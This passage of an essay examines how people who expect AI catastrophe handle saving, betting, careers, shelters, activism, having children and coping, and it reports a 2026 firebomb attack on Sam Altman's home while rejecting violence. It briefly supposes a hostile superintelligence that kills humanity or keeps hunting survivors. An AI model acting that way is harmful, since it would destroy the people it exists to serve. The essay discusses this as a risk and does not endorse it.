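Cowen suggests betting against the market instead, either by short selling, which pays when prices fall, or by buying options that pay when prices swing widely. But such a bet is only useful if it pays out while there is still something to buy. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. There is a boom in those years, so the person loses the bet, then dies when the catastrophe comes in 2032.

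The reply is right that refusing to bet on extinction reveals little about what someone believes, because a winner would have little or no time to enjoy the money. But it doesn't excuse doomers from betting on earlier events. Someone who expects AI to damage the economy for a year before it kills anyone could make money by betting on that. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a clever AI would give no such warning, but anyone who says this should still be willing to bet on how capable AI will be in two years. The post recommends intermediate bets of this kind, partly because winning several makes a person more persuasive.

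### What frightened people have done with their money

Fear of a catastrophe seems to reduce saving. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz repeats a story that nuclear strategists at RAND didn't contribute to their retirement accounts because they expected to die first. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster.

AI safety has a similar story. *No one in my org puts money in their pension* recounts a conversation at a London party in 2022, in which an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension. The account is second-hand and from memory, and several people replied that they were still saving. But after a week in which Google and OpenAI announced impressive new systems, another reader regretted every contribution he had made. Such news is a poor reason to change a thirty-year plan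 unless it greatly changes a person's estimate of the risk.

Research on nuclear war offers better evidence. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod (1986) added measures of the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard equation for the American saving rate, to test whether a greater threat made people less willing to postpone spending. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50% fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving. The link remained after they accounted for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, and they considered it broadly consistent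 with evidence from other countries and earlier years.

This doesn't prove that fear caused the lower saving. People who find it hard to save may have been more pessimistic about the world in ways the surveys missed. A world war also differs from extinction, since many who feared one may have expected to survive it. But the result is what the saving rule predicts, and it comes from ordinary people rather than a few well-paid researchers.

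People who know they will soon die change their behaviour less than one might expect. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, a fatal diagnosis moderately affects how much people give, invest and draw down their savings, but otherwise hardly changes their spending on anything except medical care. The post gives mostly social reasons why some doomers live normally. A conventional life comes with a ready-made plan and helps a person keep other people's trust, which is important for anyone trying to persuade a government that the danger is real. If this is right, sceptics can't infer much about a doomer's beliefs from their pension, because people often don't change how they live even when they fully believe they will die soon.

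### What interest rates show

If enough people saved less because they feared extinction, lenders would become scarce and interest rates would rise. With *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*, *b* at 0.98 and spending that grows by 2% a year, the saving rule balances at an interest rate of about 4%. Adding a hazard of 6.7% a year, which is Soares's 50% spread evenly over a decade, raises that rate to almost 12%. Expecting faster growth also raises the rate, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. If everyone expected spending to grow by 30% a year, the rate would be about 33% even without the hazard.

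In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning to forecast transformative AI from interest rates. Extinction and explosive growth should both raise long-term rates. They support the link with growth using data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues had argued that because 30- to 50-year rates were low, either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

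The link between growth and interest rates is less certain for AI than for ordinary growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. People will also borrow against future growth only if they expect a share of it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), by the New York University economist Caleb Maresca, models what happens when AI replaces most human labour. In the model, a household's wealth determines how much of the AI labour it controls, so households compete by saving more, but interest rates still rise. In a newer model of his, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

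Bond markets have also moved in a direction that Chow and colleagues wouldn't expect. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least fifteen trading days. In a simple model, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. The model can't distinguish between the two because money loses its value in both.

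Better AI seems unlikely to have reassured investors about extinction or led them to expect slower growth. If Maresca's newer model is right, the fall in yields could instead mean that investors had begun to take transformative AI more seriously. The study also covers fewer than twenty releases, yields began to fall before the release dates, and its results for longer-term bonds are statistically significant only if those dates were as good as random. Economists still disagree about whether fear of AI pushes yields up or down, so bond yields can't yet be used to estimate p(doom).

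If everyone shared Soares's fear and the standard theory were right, savers would earn a 12% return to compensate for the risk of never spending their savings. Someone much more worried than most investors still earns only the market rate of 4%, and has to decide whether that is enough.

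## Preparing for job loss, disruption and disaster

When Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he had left out the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about it. Other writers have tried to answer it, mostly with advice for futures that people survive. Those futures call for different preparations, since retirement savings are little help to someone whose city loses power next week.

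AI might change little, or it might take most jobs while courts, banks and police keep working as before. It might help cause a temporary disaster, such as a pandemic, a cyberattack or a long power failure. It might also make nearly everything plentiful, or kill everyone. The table shows in which of these cases common measures would help. Its entries rest on reasoning alone, because nobody seems to have tested whether people who follow this kind of advice end up better off.

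| Measure | Little change | Mass job loss, order intact | Temporary disaster | Abundance | Extinction | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency savings | Useful | Very useful | Useful if payments work | Little use | No use | People with income to spare |
| Shares, including AI shares | Useful if not overpriced | Useful if owners keep them | Risky if you must sell | Little use | No use | People who already have emergency savings |
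| Long fixed-rate debt | Depends on rates | Dangerous without savings | Dangerous without savings | Useful if rates rise | Lets you spend earlier | Borrowers with steady pay |
| Citizenship of a country rich in AI | Some use | Useful if the state shares the wealth | Depends on the country | Useful if the state shares the wealth | No use | People with scarce skills, family ties or money |
| Judgement and people skills | Useful | Useful for a while | Some use | Useful outside work | No use | Most people, given time |
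| Food, water, warmth, offline backups | Useful in ordinary emergencies | Little use | Very useful | No use | No use | Most households |
| Shelter with filtered air | No use | No use | Useful in a pandemic | No use | Probably no use | People with $10,000 or more to spare |
| Private retreat | A holiday home | Some use | Useful while supplies last | Little use | Probably no use | The rich |
| Taking a big trip now | Enjoyable | Leaves less to live on | Leaves less to live on | Costs little in hindsight | Worth it | People with savings |

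John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) lists a trip to Italy first. Levin thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2030. He argues that if it goes well, people will be so much richer that the money they saved by staying at home will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He tells readers in their thirties or younger that spending a dollar today is usually better than keeping it until after 2050.

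The careers adviser Benjamin Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends nearly the opposite. He expects wages to collapse and wants people to build up large savings before they do. Levin's argument doesn't address that possibility. When a reader raised it, Levin replied that most people don't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives, though he did endorse an emergency fund. Another reader answered, correctly, that savings can help without lasting a lifetime. This brings the two guides closer together, because it may make sense to spend money meant for 2050 now while still keeping enough for a bad year in 2030.

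### Choosing work

*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) sensibly proposes that career advice should be worth taking even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. The essay predicts that AI will take over work fastest where results are easy to check, as with routine analysis, standard drafts and simple code. It therefore recommends moving towards work where the right answer is hard to define, such as choosing which problem to solve or making a trade-off with incomplete information. METR found that AI agents did worse when tasks called for judgement, which supports this advice, at least for now.

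People also have to keep the skills they hope to sell. Doctors who routinely used AI during endoscopies performed worse once they had to work without it. A junior analyst who lets AI draft every memo may never learn to structure an argument, so the tasks people are most tempted to hand over are among the most important to practise.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, Todd has since suggested that people get either close to AI or far from it. Levin favours work that depends on human relationships. Both suggestions are reasonable for one person but work less well if millions follow them, because people who lose office jobs will compete for the remaining kinds of work and push down pay there too.

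The people building AI don't have a better plan. The journalist Jasmine Sun asked AI researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old to do, and according to Qureshi, almost all of them said "I have no idea". Sun writes in a New York Times essay, quoted in *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026), that most people she knows in the industry think "the median person is screwed".

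The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that by early August 2026 there had been no general jump in American unemployment or layoffs that could be clearly attributed to AI. Claims for unemployment benefit were low, and announced layoffs in July were the lowest in two years. Output per worker had risen, which so far is more consistent with AI helping workers than replacing them.

In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. In their August 2026 update, employment in this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Companies can stop hiring juniors long before they dismiss anyone, so this damage may hardly show in the unemployment rate. Dario Amodei has predicted that AI could displace up to half of entry-level office jobs within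 one to five years, far more than the decline so far. He runs a company that benefits if people believe AI will transform the economy, but he also sees its models early.

The current data therefore support caution about careers that start with routine office work. They don't directly support preparing for a general collapse in wages, but they can't rule one out, because companies may take years to reorganise around a technology that already works.

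### Why capital might matter more

Workers and machines have usually made each other more valuable. A hammer helps a worker earn more, but it is worth little without someone to swing it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that this mutual dependence limited inequality in the past and will disappear if machines can do all the work. Owners could then keep adding machines without needing anyone to operate them, and without strong redistribution, the people who start with the most would pull further ahead. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) describes how pay could even fall below what a person needs to live on, although automation and average wages have risen together for two centuries.

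Money would also buy more than it does now. A rich person who wants a scientific breakthrough today has to hire brilliant scientists, who are rare, hard for an outsider to recognise and often more interested in their own ideas than in a salary. If an AI could do the same research, anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of it. Talented people who start with no money would lose their main way of catching up.

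This leads to the fear of a "permanent underclass", a majority who own little, can't earn much and have no way to rise. Scott Alexander made fun of the fear in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, observing that poor people aren't spreading it. He thinks it troubles well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry that only oligarchs will have a good life.

Alexander gave his reasons more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If AI doesn't make human labour obsolete, it won't create an underclass of this kind. If it does, and the economy grows a hundredfold, then $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. Someone who saved nothing could live as well as now if charity and governments redistributed just 1% of all wealth, because 1% of that economy would equal all of today's. Governments in the United States already redistribute about 25% of income. He does think that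 people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before this growth arrives, and he recommends savings for that period.

But a household can't live on the same $25,000 that it keeps in shares. If it spends $4,000 a month, the money would run out after about six months without work, and it would own no shares when the boom came. The bad period could also be long. Between 1780 and 1840, English output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 12%.

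Some things may not become cheap either. Factories run by AI could produce far more furniture and food, but not more land in the centre of a city. If land prices rose a hundredfold along with the economy, Alexander's saver could afford far more of most goods, but their $2.5 million would buy no more land than $25,000 does today.

### Could owners lose it again?

Even heavy taxes would leave Alexander's saver well off. If the government took 90% of the gain, $25,000 would still become about $272,000. Confiscation is the greater threat, and *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that it would become much easier in an economy run by machines. Governments that seize factories today scare away the people who make them productive, but an obedient AI would keep working for whoever took over. Shareholders would have no army and do no work that anyone needed, so a government at war might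 take what they own.

The argument explains well why one restraint on governments would weaken. It is less convincing in claiming that the others would vanish, since many voters own shares through their pensions and courts can protect people who aren't economically useful. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine an all-powerful AI alongside stable property law, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. If he is right, shares are useful mainly in futures where AI can replace workers but cannot overturn the law.

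Another problem with AI shares is their price. In *Hedging the Singularity*, investors pay extra for AI shares because they serve as insurance, and anyone who buys today pays that premium too. If earlier buyers had already bid the price up fivefold in anticipation, the same hundredfold growth would multiply a new buyer's money by only 20. The economist Andrew Chen had AI agents generate nearly all of the paper, which presents a theoretical model and doesn't show how large the premium is. Alexander advises against putting everything into AI shares, and adds that people can own a share of the industry without joining an AI company.

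Todd suggests taking on long-term debt at a fixed rate, which is a bet that interest rates will rise. A loan of $100,000 over thirty years at 6% costs about $7,300 a year. If rates then rose to 10%, the borrower could cover all thirty payments by investing about $68,500 at the new rate. Economic theory supports this bet, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes, because expecting either abundance or extinction should push rates up.

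So far markets have moved the other way. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, extended their earlier study to 30 major model releases up to December 2025. Long-term yields still fell, mostly around releases that forecasters took as good news for AI progress. Falling prices would also hurt borrowers. If prices dropped by 3% a year because AI made goods cheaper, a dollar repaid in twenty years would be worth 84% more in goods than a dollar today. A borrower who lost their job would still have to pay $7,300 a year. The loan is safest for someone who has enough savings to keep paying it and so has the least need to gamble.

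### Passports and politics

If AI companies pay most of the taxes, the countries where they are based will have the most money to distribute. Todd therefore recommends citizenship of the United States or one of its close allies, and suggests that anyone planning to emigrate move before an intelligence explosion. A reader of Levin's list likewise expects a basic income to be far lower in countries with no major AI company to tax.

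Most of the world's people would find this advice hard to follow, because emigrating can take years and usually requires scarce skills, family ties or money. New citizens would also be entitled only to what the government decides to share, which could be little even in a very rich country.

For most people, government policy will matter more than any private measure. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that retraining and compensation are temporary remedies and that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaced them. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes Trammell and Patel's view that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which everyone receives a claim on other galaxies and many people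 sell theirs, creating an underclass that is "rich by 2026 standards". A law against selling the claims would prevent this, so whether the inequality becomes permanent is partly a political choice. A household can influence that choice by voting and campaigning, which costs much less than emigrating.

### Supplies, shelters and bunkers

Food, water and warmth are useful in any disaster that cuts people off for a while, whether or not AI caused it. The American government recommends keeping at least 72 hours of food. A consultant quoted by National Geographic suggests planning for 2,000 calories per person per day, which is 24,000 calories for a family of four over three days. When the Texas power grid failed in 2021, 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity and 246 people died, mostly of hypothermia, according to The Austin Chronicle. More food would not have saved most of them, so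 emergency supplies should also include a way to keep warm. To protect against cyberattacks, Levin suggests copying irreplaceable photographs and documents to a drive that isn't connected to the internet.

Some effective altruists suggest spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparing, then going back to helping prevent the worst outcomes. Both the advice and the limit are sensible, because the first few days of supplies cover the most common emergencies and each further week covers rarer ones.

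An AI researcher, called Henry in Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, is going much further. He puts the chance that AI will threaten humanity's existence within a few years at about 50%, and plans to build a shelter for less than $10,000. Fans would push air through fine filters into a tent, keeping the pressure inside slightly higher so that air leaks out rather than in. He wants it as protection against pathogens made by an AI or by someone using one. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* reports that he also wants three years of food. At 2,000 calories a day, that is about 600 kilograms of dry rice for one person, which is bulky but not very expensive.

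In *Last Line of Defense*, Ulrik Horn estimates that such shelters, if mass-produced, would cost under $10,000 in materials per person for each year of protection. The first model he describes would cost $39,000 for up to four people, for the protective shell alone. Horn has started a company to make the shelters, so he has an incentive to be optimistic. Even a perfect shelter helps only people who enter before they are infected and know when it is safe to leave.

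Rich people's retreats are more comfortable but depend on more things. Ron Hubbard, who builds bunkers in Texas, told Fortune (2024) that they start at $20,000 and average $500,000. An apartment in a converted missile silo in Kansas costs $3 million, according to The Independent. RTÉ describes a ranch that charges members $2,000 to $20,000 to join, plus $1,000 per person for the right to wait out a disaster there. Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, lists Mark Zuckerberg's underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii and Peter Thiel's New Zealand passport. Sam Altman said in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur.

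Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. One researcher who was there told the journalist Karen Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group that expected AGI to bring about "a rapture", according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025).

These purchases reveal little about how likely the owners think a disaster is. A $3 million apartment is 0.3% of a billion-dollar fortune, the same share as $300 for someone with $100,000. A bunker also wouldn't protect its owner for long if the outside world stopped working, because filters wear out, generators break and staff might leave to look after their own families. It would offer even less protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could keep searching for survivors.

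### All dead or all fine

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", objects that the likely outcomes are that everyone dies or everyone is fine. A private shelter or a stock of food would help little in either case. Jeff Kaufman has a similar view of powerful AI but plans for an ordinary future.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong against expensive measures and weak against cheap ones. Suppose that a measure costs *K*, is worth *B* in the futures where it helps and is worth nothing in the others. It pays if the chance *d* of those futures satisfies

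*d* > *K*/*B*.

If a household spends £300 on supplies that would be worth £3,000 to it in an emergency, the purchase is worthwhile only if *d*, the chance of needing them during their life, is above 10%. Someone who gives extinction a 45% chance and a good outcome 45% has 10% left for everything else, but their chance of needing the supplies could be much higher, because storms and power cuts also happen in the years before a good or terrible outcome.

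A shelter can pass the test too, for some people. Suppose a $10,000 shelter would raise Henry's chance of surviving an engineered pandemic by 20 percentage points, and he would pay that much to remove a 1-in-500 risk of death. The shelter is worth buying if he thinks the chance of such a pandemic is above 1%. For someone with less money, who would pay $10,000 only to remove a 1-in-50 risk, the chance must be above 10%. Both thresholds rise if superintelligence is likely to kill the survivors a few years later, because the shelter would add only those few years to their lives.

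Kokotajlo's two outcomes leave out the time before either one arrives, when people could lose their jobs. A person could be certain that humanity will be either dead or rich by 2040 and still have a 30% chance of being out of work for part of the 2030s. If superintelligence follows within weeks of the first mass layoffs, savings will hardly matter. If the gap lasts a year or two, savings could keep a family in its home. If it lasts ten years, few people could save enough, and the rest would depend mainly on government support.

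## Changing one's work, family plans and outlook

Some people who take the danger seriously would rather make it less likely than rely on savings and supplies, which can only soften the effects of AI on one household. In 2014 Nate Soares left the technology industry to work on AI risk for a third of his previous salary. Soares and Yudkowsky note in *What does it do to your daily life* that Yudkowsky had started more than ten years earlier, founding MIRI in 2000, when he was about twenty.

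### Safety work, resignations and donations

AI safety research is the obvious choice for someone with the right skills, but it can backfire. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up making it more capable. For example, Paul Christiano helped develop training on human ratings as a safety technique, and it later made chatbots such as ChatGPT far more useful. Mowshowitz thinks the worst jobs are improving the models' core abilities and raising money for that work. He considers building products on top of the models less bad, and he approves of probing them for weaknesses.

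He also advises against investing in AI companies that might run short of money, which conflicts with the idea of holding AI shares as insurance against losing a job. He makes an exception for most technology giants, because they have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can build. The worry applies most clearly to new shares, since buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly.

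Researchers who resign from an AI company lose their salary and influence there, and the company can usually replace them. But they can then speak freely, and people may take a warning more seriously if the person giving it gave up money to do so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) Jacob Coxon's resignation reached an enormous audience, but most resignations get little attention. Evan Hubinger gave much the same warning and kept his job, so an employee who mainly wants to alert the public has reason to find out first how much they can say from inside.

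People whose skills are worth more elsewhere can donate. Henry, the AI researcher who planned a home shelter against pathogens, gives a third of his income to organisations that study AI risks, according to the Greek news site in.gr.

### Can one person's effort matter?

Suppose that a person's work lowers the chance of extinction by *δ*, with *N* lives at stake, while private preparation would lower the risk of death by *ε* for each of the *n* people in their household. The work saves more lives on average if

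*δ* × *N* > *ε* × *n*.

If preparation lowers the risk to each member of a family of four by one in a thousand, the right side is 0.004. With eight billion lives at stake, the work is better if *δ* is above one in two trillion.

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge stake. They should if the probability is made up, since someone could claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that almost any activity would save the world. But *δ* can also be a share of a joint effort. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each person's average share would be one in a million, or an expected 8,000 lives. A vote in a large election has value for the same reason, even though it almost never decides the result.

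The average share can still overstate what a new researcher contributes. The 10,001st researcher will probably add less than the first, and someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled adds almost nothing. The work could also do harm. Suppose a researcher has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 800. If the two chances are reversed, the result is an expected loss of 800 lives. Because a huge stake also makes mistakes worse, knowing whether the work helps is more important than knowing exactly how much.

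Donors face the same uncertainty. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the most effective ones save a life for roughly $5,000. If spending a billion dollars on AI safety lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each $5,000 would save 400 lives on average. A reduction of only 0.0025 points would be enough to match GiveWell's charities. Trials have shown that malaria nets save lives, but nobody can measure how much spending on AI safety lowers the risk, so the case for it rests on judgement.

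The argument is also very demanding, because it seems to imply that taking any evening off is wrong. Henry has turned down romantic relationships to devote himself to his work. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of sacrifice is often counterproductive, since exhausted people help less and may be unable to use a good opportunity that comes later. The argument is also weak for someone who cares only about their own survival, because they would gain far more from a one-in-a-thousand improvement in their own chances than from a one-in-a-million improvement in everybody's.

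### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

Writing to a representative takes about an hour and requires no technical knowledge. By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI holds legal demonstrations and encourages its members to contact politicians. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

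In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, asking the company to say it would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors did too. The strikes drew press coverage, but neither company agreed to stop. A hunger strike shows that someone is serious and puts only their own health at risk. It puts the most pressure on a government holding the striker in prison, because officials are responsible for keeping prisoners alive, whereas an AI company has no such duty and can wait for the strike to end.

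Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, but few voters rank it among their top issues. Protesters therefore have to make people who already agree with them care enough to vote on it. A march can remind people of something they already believe, but nobody has shown that AI protests have this effect.

Activism can end relationships. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, divorced her husband, who did not share her view that mass protests against companies like OpenAI were needed. She told Business Insider that a strong moral conviction had put her priorities in order and that she liked living this way, in.gr reports.

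### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that it briefly set a gate alight and that nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside.

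AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the defendant pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal firearm and explosives charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. He had not been convicted of any charge as of 8 July, when a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

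His state of mind is in dispute. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. In April she accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to win a billionaire's support (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said that month that there was no evidence of mental illness and that he "understood what he believed his mission to be" (Courthouse News' *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*). In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, though his lawyers were not seeking it then. The diagnosis weakens Jenkins's claim about mental illness but doesn't settle what he intended.

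According to court filings, Moreno-Gama wrote that AI was a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Prosecutors say he carried a document that threatened Altman and urged people to go after others it named. In *On AI Doom*, newellstreet writes that Moreno-Gama had published an essay about near-certain extinction a couple of months earlier, and that his beliefs were not far from those of some leading researchers.

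The belief that AI will destroy humanity explains very little about why someone turns to violence. The 17% of American adults who told Politico that this was almost certain to happen amount to about 45 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Still, a warning that reaches millions will reach some who are ill or desperate. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a part in the attack, though he also wrote that fear about AI "is justified". People who expect a catastrophe can't remove the risk that their warnings will prompt violence without hiding what they believe, but they can say clearly that violence is wrong.

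Yudkowsky and Soares reject violence by individuals. It is wrong to try to kill people for doing legal work, and it would fail by the doomers' own theory. If a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, injuring one executive would achieve nothing, because his colleagues and competitors would carry on. An attack would also make it easier to dismiss everyone who warns about AI as a dangerous fanatic, and harder to get the international agreement that they think could save humanity.

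Critics reply that Yudkowsky wants states to be willing to destroy illegal data centres. He distinguishes this from individual violence because a treaty would announce its rules in advance and apply them to everybody, so anyone could avoid force by obeying. A lone attacker's victims have no such choice. The same distinction separates police from vigilantes, and a person can accept it while rejecting Yudkowsky's treaty.

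Huge stakes do not justify every act, though they might tempt someone to think so. The harm of an attack is almost certain and the benefit speculative, and a person who has talked himself into violence has strong reasons to doubt his own judgement. In November 2025, Stop AI announced that one of its founders had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. The group told the police and warned the companies' security teams.

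### Having children

David Krueger has decided not to have children. Mowshowitz, whose estimate of the risk is even higher, recommends having them. He thinks children make the world better even if it then ends, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist.

How long a child could expect to live depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a baby would otherwise live to 80. If the danger adds a 6.7% risk of death every year, or about 50% over a decade, the average life falls to about 14 years. If the risk is 50% over the first ten years and then disappears, the average is about 42 years, because half the babies reach 80. Two couples who agree with Soares about the next decade could therefore have very different expectations for a child.

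The average doesn't settle whether to have a child. Many people think that nobody is worse off if a couple decides not to have a child, but that a child who dies at ten loses a great deal. On that view, a high risk of early death is a good reason not to have children, even if their short lives would be happy. Mowshowitz could answer that every parent creates someone who will die, and that people had children through centuries when many children died young. But those parents usually had less choice and could hope that some of their children would survive.

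*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is by a parent who doesn't know whether their infant daughter will reach adolescence. Her mother wrote her a letter saying that her parents might not be able to offer her a good world but hoped to offer her a good childhood and "a house filled with love". They measure success by the years they can give her, however many there are.

Children also take time that parents could spend on preventing the catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the loss is smaller than it looks, because a person can do only so much creative work in a day. He can think of very few people whose work might be important enough to change his advice. He wouldn't hide the danger from his children, any more than he would hide nuclear war. But he sees no use in telling a child that they may not grow up, since the child can do nothing about it except worry.

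### Leaving university and living for today

Alice Blair, who started at MIT in 2023, told Forbes in 2025 that she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated. She left and took a job at the Center for AI Safety. Other students leave because they expect AI to automate their future careers and want to earn while they can.

Blair had a job that served her purpose. A student who leaves university without such a job gives up the degree, and safety organisations may prefer applicants who finished. If AI progress then slows, that student will compete for ordinary work with people who have degrees. A student who takes a leave of absence, which many universities allow, loses much less if the forecast is wrong.

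Aella, a sex worker and researcher with a large following on X, expects AI to end humanity. According to in.gr, she is spending her savings, trying new drugs and organising the most intense orgies she can. She has also frozen her eggs, which suggests she thinks there may be a future in which to use them. Zoren Larson, a technology entrepreneur in Florida, is preparing for a world where AI does the intellectual work and attractive, sociable and funny people have the advantage.

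Mowshowitz recommends having a bit more fun than usual and not putting off the things you most want to do. But he thinks living only for fun becomes empty after a few months, or a year at most, while the future fills you with dread. Even someone who expects doom within ten years has time to run out of money, damage their health and lose the trust of people they need. They may also find it hard to admit their forecast was wrong if being wrong would ruin them.

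Mowshowitz has seen people make drastic choices because of confident beliefs about the future that turned out to be wrong. Cate Hall has admitted that she once did this, and another person reports dozens of similar cases. Mowshowitz mainly blames a social cascade, in which people took each other's confidence as evidence. Someone who is about to quit a degree or empty a savings account because all their friends expect the world to end has reason to ask how many of those friends worked it out for themselves.

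Plans made in fear can also change quickly. A few weeks after Henry first spoke to Business Insider, he had given up on his home shelter and was trying to buy land in California for his friends and their families. People whose views are changing this fast are much safer making choices they can reverse.

How people respond also depends on temperament. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes how living as if there were no tomorrow makes its author anxious rather than motivated, and favours continuing to believe that there is always next year. A slow life also leaves a person free to take opportunities that are worthwhile only if AI arrives late. Someone who loves risk might choose differently and be no less rational.

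### Expecting doom calmly

In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy Brennan introduces an article about people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, describes AI as his third terminal condition, after ageing, which he was born with, and multiple sclerosis. Brennan objected that losing 42 of the 47 years predicted by an actuarial table would be upsetting. The interviewees answered that those years were never guaranteed, because they could have died in a car accident, from cancer or in a nuclear war. Brennan came to see AI as a much worse version of a problem everyone already has.

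The numbers give this some support. A 6.7% annual risk of death is nearly a hundred times what a healthy young adult faces, but it is about what an American in their early eighties faces, and many people of that age are cheerful. But they have usually had a long life already, and they expect their families and their work to outlast them. One of Brennan's readers made this second point, saying that he takes comfort in the thought that people will remember his work, and that extinction would leave no one to remember it.

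Trying to prevent the disaster can be worthwhile even for people who say they have no control over it, just as campaigning can be worthwhile although nobody controls the outcome of an election. Another reader found it odd that such people spend all their working hours on prevention. The calm people seem to have given up the feeling that survival depends on them personally. Ben Woden, an operations manager at a fellowship programme for AI researchers, told Brennan he would rather "die fighting", and explained that he meant doing his job, not bombing a data centre.

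The Velcro City blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* accuses the interviewees of playing at a fear they don't feel, and contrasts them with people who turn up at town meetings to oppose data centres. One interviewee recommends the good whiskey, and another has stopped being careful with money. The criticism of their comfort is fair, because someone who struggles to pay the rent can't follow much of this advice. But their comfort is weaker evidence that their fear is insincere, since people with a fatal diagnosis often live much as before, and some doomers, including Soares, accepted a large loss of income.

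Yudkowsky offered a bleaker kind of comfort in "Death with Dignity", an essay he published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment and proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, which they earn by improving the odds of survival. If *s* is the chance of survival, the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), and each doubling of the odds earns one unit:

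dignity gained = log₂(new odds/old odds).

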